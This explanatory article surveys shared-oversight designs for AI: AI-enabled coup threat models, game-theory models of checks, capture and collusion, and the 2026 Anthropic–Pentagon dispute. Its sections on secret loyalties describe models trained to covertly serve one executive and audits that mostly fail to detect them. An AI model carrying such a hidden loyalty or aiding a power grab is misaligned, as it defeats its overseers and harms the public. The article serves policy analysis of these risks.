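# Multi-stakeholder and global coalition models for checking AI developers and governments against each other

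## Why a single overseer of advanced AI may not be enough

Shared oversight of AI is any arrangement in which several parties can each inspect and restrain whoever controls the most capable AI systems. The parties may be companies, branches of one government, outside testers, civil society groups or foreign states. Interest in such arrangements grew out of a worry that AI could come to do much of the work of soldiers, officials, engineers and strategists. Whoever commanded it might then be able to impose their will on everyone else, with nobody able to stop or remove them. Writers on AI policy call that outcome concentration of power.

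An overseer strong enough to control the developers of advanced AI may also be strong enough to take their systems for itself. This complicates the usual approach to a dangerous industry, which is to appoint a regulator.

### What developers and governments control

A frontier developer is a company or public project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, judged to be within a few months of one another in capability. A frontier developer holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The developer also owns or rents the chips that provide its processing capacity, or "compute", and employs the few people who would know where to look if someone had tampered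 with the training.

A government makes the laws that developers work under and can fine them or break them up. It commands the police and the armed forces. It can classify a programme as secret, which keeps out foreign rivals and may also keep out judges, legislators and journalists.

Without outside oversight, AI developers police themselves. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Governments also need oversight, and a supplier that can refuse their requests is one of the few parties able to check them early. Mukunda's Bloomberg column, which appeared in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта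 на правителствата*, mentions that Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, which led to an open dispute with the US Department of Defense.

Giving governments more power to check AI companies, or the reverse, tends to weaken the other side as a safeguard. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that more government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab harder for a company and easier for an official. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that audits capable of finding hidden loyalties in AI models would hinder a company planning a coup, but would also take away a well-meaning company's hidden means of disabling its systems if a government abused them. Hadshar compared the problem to framing the US Constitution,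 where every power that checks another needs a check of its own.

### How AI could remove the need for followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the danger. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. This standard differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work that people do. It covers fewer fields but requires greater ability in each, and it also includes robots that could replace soldiers.

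The argument starts from the fact that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often declined to join coups, and even dictators must keep their generals' support. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they were rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

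If drones and robots fully replaced soldiers, and software replaced officials, a leader would no longer need either group's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues accept that armed forces will be wary of such systems, but think military competition will push them to deploy the systems anyway, probably in a rush if there is a crisis. A plotter would not have to automate the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

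In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast episode from August 2025, Davidson explained how such small forces can win. He said soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make their success look certain. He thought a tenth of an automated force might be enough, provided the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

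The report identifies three risk factors that can operate together or separately: AI loyal to institutional leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

AI can be made loyal to a leader openly. A head of state might insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers might train it to follow both the law and the leader without settling which comes first when they conflict. A better rule is hard to write because someone has to decide, for instance, what an armed robot should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

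An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the developer. One generation of models with such a loyalty could help build it into the next, until compromised systems reached the government or the army. Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that doing this unnoticed would still be very difficult.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) has since provided some direct evidence on detection. It describes the first test models with deliberately planted secret loyalties, built at three sizes. Auditors who could question the models but not look inside them did better once they knew whom a model favoured, but their success rate stayed low overall. Screening the training data reliably identified the doctored samples. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Davidson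 and colleagues cite, a team that could only question a model missed its hidden objective, while teams with the training data found it. Detection therefore looks feasible for now, but it depends on records that the developer holds and may decline to hand over.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if no system has a hidden loyalty. Developers already use their models for months before anyone else does. Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it that June. In 2026 it held back Claude Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for public release. The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. There are good safety reasons to restrict such a model, but doing so leaves fewer people able to match those who keep access.

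A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal once AI does AI research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. If that happened, a rival four months behind would be about as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT.

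### Why defenders might not be able to use AI too

The most serious objection to this account is that defenders would have AI as well. Courts, rival companies and loyal officers could all use it to expose or block a plot. When AXRP host Daniel Filan raised this objection, Davidson answered that the plotters would still have an advantage. Exclusive access would give them better AI than their opponents. If systems loyal to the plotters were already in place, their opponents' AI might offer excellent advice, but it could not load itself onto robots that the government controls or exercise an agency's legal powers.

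This reply is more convincing for heads of state than for companies. A president can publicly demand obedient systems and claim a legitimate reason. A company has to hide what it is doing, and Davidson concedes that this may be very hard. Someone could run a better test on a stored copy of the weights five years later and find the secret loyalty. A real automated army would also consist of hundreds of different AI systems, and the company would eventually have to control all of them without being caught by military reviewers, who already worry about foreign sabotage.

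A later set of estimates supports the same conclusion. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post republished from Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. This figure is low mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from gut estimates and a simple model, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. Government oversight of companies is a real protection, but it disappears if the two sides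 join forces, which is a reason to want third parties involved in oversight.

### The proposed remedies

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help plant secret loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. To enforce these rules, they propose audits with access to training data and code, and security strong enough to withstand a developer's own senior executives.

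They also want more people to have the means to resist. Developers would tell employees, outside auditors and legislators from all major parties what their models can do and who is using how much compute. Contracts would let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. Several stakeholders would have access to the AI itself, with different limits for different abilities:

- Skill in strategy should spread widely, and where that is unsafe it should still reach all political parties and foreign governments.
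- Hacking ability should go first to the people who defend critical systems.
- Employees and auditors should share the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can plant a loyalty the others are unable to detect.
- Military capabilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove these protections, but argues that some are hard for one party to remove. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and cutting off shared information would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. The paper adds that many would-be usurpers act only when they see an easy opportunity. Both points are reasonable, but the first assumes that the other parties will still be strong enough to resist, so it is mainly an argument for acting early.

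### Concentration without a coup

Power could also concentrate gradually, without anyone deliberately seizing it. Hadshar described to Qureshi how this might happen in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits to a population without jobs. Voters go along because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read.

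The sketch's economics resemble the "resource curse" of oil states, whose rulers live off oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. A government that drew most of its income from AI companies would need productive taxpayers less, and a strike by workers whom AI had already replaced would achieve nothing. Hadshar also worries that people will depend on AI to understand very rapid change, and that the AI will favour the companies that supply it.

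Hadshar thinks the strongest objection to her view is that almost everybody, including many people who are powerful today, would lose from a permanent concentration of power, so they might be expected to prevent it. She answers that institutions may be too slow, that a permanent shift of power may look like ordinary corruption, and that wars or unemployment will compete for attention. High returns on capital could also buy off part of the elite. All this is speculative, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that power may stay distributed by default, either because AI turns out weaker than feared or because ordinary regulation is enough. But if Hadshar is right, safeguards that respond only to illegal acts would never be triggered.

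### What a working check requires

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration of power alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available checks would fail. A check is one party's practical ability to learn what another is doing and to stop, correct or punish it, and it has four parts.

*Information* means that the overseer can find out what is happening early enough to respond, without relying on the word of the party it oversees. *Authority to act* is a recognised right to intervene, whether it comes from a law, a contract, a treaty or a company's charter. *Practical capacity to act* is the skill, staff, compute, money or force needed to use that right. *Independence* means that the overseen party cannot buy, dismiss or intimidate the overseer. *Capture* occurs when an overseer loses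 its independence and comes to serve the party it oversees. *Collusion* is a bargain between the parties not to check each other, and formal models can help show when such bargains hold.

An overseer that lacks one of the four ingredients can fail even if it has the other three. The East India Company was a private corporation that ruled much of India, collected taxes, ran courts and eventually commanded an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. In the 1770s, Parliament could demand the Company's papers and made the laws that governed it. The British state was also strong enough to take the Company over, as it did after the Indian uprising of 1857. But in the 1770s, Mukunda writes, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held the Company's shares or took its pay. The Company had just raised taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million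 people, yet it went on ruling for more than eighty years. Shareholding does not prove that members sold their votes, and the delay surely had other causes, but Parliament was plainly not independent enough of the Company.

The main designs for sharing oversight of AI supply these ingredients in different ways.

| Design | Who checks whom | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and contracts | AI developers and a national government check each other | Lawsuits, regulation, terms of service, refusal to buy or sell |
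| Access for outsiders | Independent evaluators (outside organisations that test models or examine safety practices) and legislators check companies and government programmes | Tests, access to staff and records, published findings |
| Multi-stakeholder bodies | Governments, companies and civil society check one another | Formal seats and joint decisions on rules |
| An international AGI project | Member states check one another and the host country | Weighted votes and thresholds above one half |
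| Treaty coalitions | Groups of states check the leading AI powers and their own members | Inspections, control of chip supplies, access to markets |
| Shared keys and off-switches | Several key-holders check whoever operates a model | Cryptographic locks that open only when enough key-holders agree |

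## When mutual checks hold and when they collapse

A party with the information, authority, capacity and independence to check another may still have little reason to do so, or may agree not to in return for some benefit. Political theorists and economists have studied this problem for more than two centuries, mostly in constitutions, pollution control and military juntas. Their models help explain why some mutual checks last and others collapse.

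### Rival branches of government

The classic statement of mutual checks is James Madison's *Federalist No. 51*, published in February 1788 during the campaign for the new US Constitution. Madison wanted to stop the legislature, the president and the courts from taking over one another's powers. He thought outside limits had proved inadequate, so the parts of the government would have to restrain one another.

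For that to work, officials needed both the legal means and the personal motives to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. An official who resists encroachment to protect their own importance also protects the public, whatever their intent. If the legislature controlled judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would exist only in name. Defences also had to match the danger. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers.

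Self-interest can also lead two officials to share the gains instead of fighting over them. Madison partly answered this problem in a later essay, *Federalist No. 62*, which Tsebelis (2002) quotes in *Veto Players*. He wrote that the less alike two chambers are, the less likely they are to form "sinister combinations".

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, built a formal model of checks between branches of government. A constitution cannot specify what officials should do in every situation, which leaves room for abuse, and elections restrain officials only partly. Separate branches help if their interests conflict and neither can make policy without the other's agreement.

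A simplified example with invented numbers shows why agreement matters. Suppose officials can steal up to 100 from the treasury each year, and voters can punish them only by dismissing them. Officials value money due next year at 90% of the same sum today. A lone ruler who steals everything gets 100 and loses office. A ruler who steals an amount *r* every year and stays in office gets *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* and so on, or 10*r* in total. Voters therefore have to tolerate theft of 10 a year, because a ruler allowed less would do better to steal the 100 and lose office.

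If two branches have separate access to the treasury, each can take whatever the other leaves. Each therefore compares 10*r* with 100 − *r*, and shows restraint only if it can steal about 9.1 a year. The public loses about 18 a year instead of 10. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), an earlier version of their work, Persson, Roland and Tabellini warned about this "common pool" problem, in which dividing power makes citizens worse off.

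The result changes if both branches must approve all spending. Suppose one branch sets the total budget and only the other can profit from padding it. The first branch gains nothing from theft and could lose office over it, so it refuses to pad the budget, and theft falls below 10. But if the two secretly agree to split the proceeds, they behave like a single ruler, and theft returns to 10.

Formal separation does not guarantee that the branches have different interests. Persson and colleagues note that in parliamentary systems, where the legislature chooses the government, the appointment rules have to discourage collusion. Robinson and Torvik assume in *Endogenous Presidentialism* that a president has more power over their own coalition than a prime minister does, so a presidential system can separate powers without providing more checks. Similarly, a company's board could fail to check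 a chief executive who picks its members.

The model also assumes that voters can still dismiss everyone involved. This is a safe assumption for ordinary corruption in a democracy, but much less safe if AI lets a leader do without soldiers and officials, because the leader could then ignore the election.

### Giving a third party the right to punish

Regulators and companies deal with each other for years, which creates its own opportunities for collusion. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) explain this with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. The firm can evade the rules or make a real effort to cut its sulphur emissions. The agency can insist on every rule or be flexible about minor violations. The table gives the annual amount of sulphur removed and the firm's annual costs in each case.

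| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes an effort | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, evasion costs the firm less whatever the agency does, and strict enforcement removes more sulphur whatever the firm does. If both act on this, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. If they expect to keep meeting, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then retaliate, which can sustain the better outcome.

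Long relationships also make corruption easier. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found more cooperation where an agency dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and hired from the industry. These conditions also let an inspector and a firm gradually learn whether they can trust each other with a bribe. Agencies often rotate their inspectors to prevent this, but rotation also makes honest cooperation harder.

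A regulator can stop punishing violations long before it is fully captured. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a number, α, between 0 and 1. A partly captured regulator values each outcome at α times its value to the firm plus (1 − α) times its value to the public. Suppose, for illustration, that payoffs to the firm and the public run from 1 to 4. If the firm cheats and the regulator punishes it, the firm and the public each get 2, so the regulator also values that outcome at 2. If the regulator lets the firm get away with it, the firm gets 4 and the public gets 1, so the regulator values that outcome at 1 + 3α. The regulator will therefore stop punishing the firm once α exceeds one third.

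Ayres and Braithwaite think some sympathy for the firm can be good. A regulator that cares somewhat about a firm's costs will be less inclined to demand expensive, useless equipment from a firm that has already solved the problem another way. They want to preserve this reasonableness while preventing regulators from ignoring cheating.

Their solution is *tripartism*, which makes a public interest group a full third party to the relationship between the regulator and the firm. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in their negotiations, and has the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. If the regulator ignores a violation, the group can take the firm to court itself and can also punish the regulator for failing to act.

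In workplace safety, the group could be a trade union rather than a charity. Its elected representatives would accompany inspectors, receive their reports and challenge decisions not to prosecute. Most Australian states had recently adopted similar reforms when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote. For car quality, the group might be an association of car rental companies. Any such group needs money, expertise and some power of its own to use its legal rights.

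A firm could also try to capture the group. Adding an overseer to watch the group would raise the same problem, as would every overseer added after that. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose *contestable guardianship*, in which different groups compete for the seat and people within each group compete to represent it. If a firm captures the representative, members can elect someone else, or leave and found a rival group. The firm would then have to capture the present group and everyone who might replace it.

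Even without newcomers, more groups raise the firm's costs. If *N* groups can each prosecute, the firm has to capture all *N* as well as the regulator. One of them may also refuse a bribe of any size, and the firm will then have wasted whatever it spent on the others. If each of ten groups had an independent 20% chance of being incorruptible, the firm would have about an 11% chance of being able to buy them all.

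This may not work so well in practice. Groups may prefer a dramatic fight to a useful settlement, because conflict attracts members and donations. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states was less effective where workers were more involved, although he measured involvement by complaints, which bad enforcement could itself have increased. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups become unreasonable mainly when regulators shut them out, since a symbolic victory is then the best they can get. This is plausible, but they describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. A critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups have to influence regulation, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to serve the public better.

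A formal model gives tripartism more qualified support. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) consider a regulator that may side with the industry, and a public hearing where advocacy groups can try to change the regulator's proposed rule. The best way to regulate prices then depends partly on how well those groups supervise the regulator.

Contestable guardianship is hard to apply to advanced AI because newcomers cannot easily enter the field. Examining a frontier model takes scarce experts, a lot of compute and access that the developer controls. Sharing everything the regulator knows with every member of a group would also be reckless if that information included model weights or instructions for a cyberattack. A workable version would probably give a few vetted groups full access and give others a realistic way to replace them.

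### Two regulators instead of one

A government can also make it more expensive for a firm to buy a regulator's silence by dividing the regulator into separate overseers. Suppose that hiding a failed safety test is worth 100 to a firm, and that an overseer who reveals it earns 60 in pay or reputation. If there is only one overseer, the firm can offer 61 for silence and still come out 39 ahead. If two overseers know about the test, the firm has to pay both, because either one can expose it. That costs more than 120, so the firm is better off letting the result come out.

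More generally, *n* overseers who each earn *w* by revealing a fact can protect the public as long as hiding the fact is worth less than *n* × *w* to the firm. But this works only under fairly demanding conditions. If two overseers answer to one minister who can bury their reports, the firm needs to bribe only the minister. If each overseer holds half of the evidence and neither half proves anything alone, the firm can bribe whichever overseer is cheaper. If the two share a single reward of 60 and negotiate together, an offer of 61 is enough for both. Threats may also cost the firm less than bribes. Rewarding disclosure also invites false accusations unless someone can verify the facts.

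The potential gain from wrongdoing is a bigger difficulty for AI. A company might gain a great deal by hiding a defect, but somebody hiding a plan to seize control of a country would gain far more. If the secret in the example were worth 6,000, preventing a cover-up would take more than a hundred overseers at 60 each. Such rewards can deter ordinary misconduct at reasonable cost. Against an attempted takeover, the public would have to rely more on overseers who refuse on principle or who expect to suffer under the new ruler.

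Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, make a subtler case for dividing regulation among several regulators. They assume that regulators are self-interested and ask firms for bribes. A regulator who sees everything about a firm knows how much silence is worth to it and can charge accordingly. One who sees only part of the firm's affairs does not know this, so to be sure of a deal they have to ask for a modest sum that the firm would accept whatever the rest of its affairs look like. The government can then keep regulators honest with smaller rewards. Laffont and Martimort acknowledge that the result holds only if regulators make such safe offers rather than gamble on a large bribe.

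Overseers should know about the same dangerous fact if the firm is to pay both for their silence, but different things if each is to stay unsure what its silence is worth. An AI regulator could combine these approaches by giving several bodies access to the results of the most important safety tests and dividing the rest of the developer's records among them.

Dividing oversight between regulators has a drawback even if nobody is corrupt. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) presents a related model in which two regulators leave a firm with less profit from its private information than one would, but also make the outcome less efficient.

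### Why three rivals can be safer than two

All the arrangements so far rely on the backing of courts and elections. Between states, or inside a government that has stopped obeying its own laws, there may be nobody to enforce the rules. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) ask which groups can hold together under those conditions. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a later version in 2008.

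Suppose three rulers, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half of the total power can permanently expel the rest. The total is 12, so any two of them can expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel its partner. For example, if B and C expelled A, C would have 5 of the remaining 9 and could expel B. The weaker member of every possible pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three survive.

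A, B and C protect one another even without goodwill, because each needs a second party's help against the third. This protection lasts until one party can beat the other two together. If A has a power of 3 and B has a power of 4, that happens once C's power exceeds 7.

The same reasoning gives less obvious results when the numbers or the rules change:

| Powers | Share needed to expel others | Outcome |
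|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | More than half | 5 expels 4 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | More than half | All three stay |
| 3, 4 and 8 | More than half | 8 expels both |
| 3, 4, 5 and 10 | More than half | 3, 4 and 5 expel 10 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | More than two thirds | 4 and 5 expel 3 |

In the case with a fourth ruler of power 10, the other three can remove that ruler because they have a combined power of 12 and can trust one another once they have won. None of them wants to side with the fourth ruler, who would expel them next. A group of weaker parties can therefore remove a much stronger one if their combined power is greater and no member would dominate afterwards.

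The two-thirds case is more worrying because the higher threshold fails to protect the weakest member. Once A is gone, C has only 5 of 9, which is less than two thirds, so C cannot expel B. B can therefore safely join C in expelling A. A rule that makes betrayal harder also makes it safer for two strong parties to combine against a third. This matters for weighted voting in an international AGI project, although votes there would operate under a treaty and expulsion would not be the only possible decision.

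Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. They disagree with an older prediction they quote from the economist Gordon Tullock, who expected junta members to plot against each other until only one man remained.

The model makes several strong assumptions:

- Everyone knows how powerful everyone else is, and power does not change except through expulsion.
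- Fighting costs nothing, expelled members never return, and the winners do not inherit their power.
- Members want as large a share of the spoils as possible, so they prefer a smaller ruling group as long as they are in it.
- Nobody can make a binding promise.

The assumption that power stays constant fits AI least well. If C's power grew by 10% a month while A and B stood still, it would pass 7 in the fourth month. A and B would have to notice and respond before then, and C would have a strong reason to hide its progress. If AI research sped up as sharply as Davidson thinks possible, they might have less time than a treaty negotiation normally takes. If all three grew at the same rate, the balance would hold, so sharing AI capabilities could help maintain it.

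Several of the other assumptions fit states badly. War between nuclear powers would be catastrophic for both sides, so neither could simply expel the other even with a clear advantage. In the model, this resembles a high threshold for expulsion. It suggests that the United States and China might find it fairly safe to exclude everyone else from advanced AI, because neither would need third countries for protection against the other. Middle powers would then need something the two leaders could not easily replace, such as chip-making equipment.

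For companies, the main problem is that they operate under laws. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and it usually cannot eliminate a rival by force. Enforceable promises allow many useful checks, but they could also undermine the balance among A, B and C. If C could bind itself never to expel B, B could safely help C expel A. A winner might also take over a loser's staff, chips or model weights, which would make each victory more valuable and the next one easier.

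A ruler who escapes these mutual checks still has to keep subordinates from plotting. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes dictators who put loyalists in jobs that require competence, and who restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. These losses of competence and efficiency have limited what dictators can do. AI that was both highly competent and completely loyal would remove much of this trade-off.

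### The cost of too many vetoes

If every party in a system can stop every other, the system may be unable to act. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change current policy. In the US government these are the president, the House and the Senate, and in a coalition government they include its member parties. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) argues that change becomes less likely as veto players become more numerous, disagree more with one another, and are more united internally.

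Suppose three parties have to agree on how strictly to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. The current level is 4, and their preferred levels are 6, 8 and 9. Each accepts only proposals closer to its preferred level than 4 is. The party at 6 therefore accepts anything between 4 and 8, and since the others do too, any proposal in that range can pass. If the party at 9 writes the proposal, it will choose something just below 8. The party at 6 would propose 6. If a fourth party that prefers 3 must also agree, it rejects any increase, the others reject any decrease, and regulation stays at 4.

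Tsebelis does not regard such stability as good or bad in itself, because it benefits only people who like the current policy. For shared oversight of AI, much depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. Each additional veto helps a developer that may train a new model unless every overseer votes to stop it, but restrains a developer that may train the model only after every overseer approves. Designers can also choose a rule in between, such as a k-of-n scheme, which requires agreement from k of the n key-holders.

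Vetoes also affect who makes decisions. Tsebelis argues that judges and civil servants become more active where legislators cannot change the law, and that a presidential government unable to solve its problems may fall to a military regime. Voters may also tire of deadlock. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) discuss several Latin American presidents, some in favour of free markets and some opposed, who argued that their countries needed radical reform and won popular support for loosening the checks on their own power. A badly designed check can therefore help to create the unchecked ruler it was meant to prevent. A leader could easily cite an AI race to make the same argument for loosening checks.

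When several bodies share a decision, each can blame the others for the result. This weakens elections as a check, because voters have to know whom to vote out. Published votes with written reasons help, though they cannot show who caused an informal delay.

Slow decisions may be the most serious drawback of mutual checks on AI. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* notes that most of the field assumes governments with more veto players keep their commitments better but adapt more slowly. This trade-off need not be equally severe for every decision. One overseer could have the power to order a short pause in an emergency, while a permanent ban or the release of a dangerous model would require broad agreement. Someone would occasionally abuse the emergency power, so it would have to expire quickly unless others renewed it.

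### Conditions for mutual checks to hold

Each of these conditions can be tested against an actual law, contract or treaty:

1. No party can take a dangerous step alone. List everyone whose refusal would stop, for example, a secret training run or the release of model weights. If the list contains only one person, or people whom one person can dismiss, the condition fails.
2. At least two overseers can discover the same violation separately. Take a known past violation and ask whether each would have found it using only its own access.
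3. The overseers do not depend on the same people. Trace who appoints them, pays them, can dismiss them and can suppress their reports.
4. Someone has both a reason and the means to expose a violation. Compare what the violator would gain with the cost of buying or frightening every overseer into silence, including those who care about something other than money.
5. Others can replace an overseer that has sold out. Estimate how long a new organisation would need to get the staff, money and access to take over, and check whether a replacement has ever happened.
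6. No member can overpower all the others together, and no two members can safely exclude the rest. Use several measures of power, including compute, model capability, money and military force, because the strongest party may differ from one to another.
7. The others can respond before the balance changes. Add up the time they need to notice that one party is pulling ahead, agree on a response and carry it out, then compare it with the time that party needs to become unstoppable.
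8. Deadlock leaves the public safe. Work out what the developer or government may lawfully do on the day after the overseers fail to agree, and whether anybody can still order a temporary stop.

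## How AI developers and the US government have restrained each other

Anthropic and the US government clashed twice in 2026. In the first dispute, the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for two purposes, and the government tried to cut it off from federal work. In the second, the government put export controls on two of the company's models, and a worldwide shutdown followed. The disputes show how much each side could learn about the other, what it could legally and practically stop, and how well it withstood pressure.

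### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce its terms.

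In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's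 life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He offered to help improve them, and to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide military policy. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Common Dreams, called the demand "a simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions. Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected on more practical grounds, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

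The Pentagon has a strong case that the government, not a company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and few people would want an officer to need a company's permission in the middle of an operation. But an "any lawful use" clause restrains the military only as much as the law does. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the only specific US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time. The government's use of purchased data, Amodei's example, is also legal. Both refusals therefore concerned areas where the law left the government much freedom.

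### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

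At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

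Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off access. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in force.

### Why two courts reached different results

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

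In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the law covered hidden attacks and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

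Lin thought the official explanation was a pretext. The Pentagon's whole case for the designation rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

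The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. As the National Law Review explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the law depended on a supplier's actions rather than its motives.

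| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in dispute | Subverting a system | Manipulating a product |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

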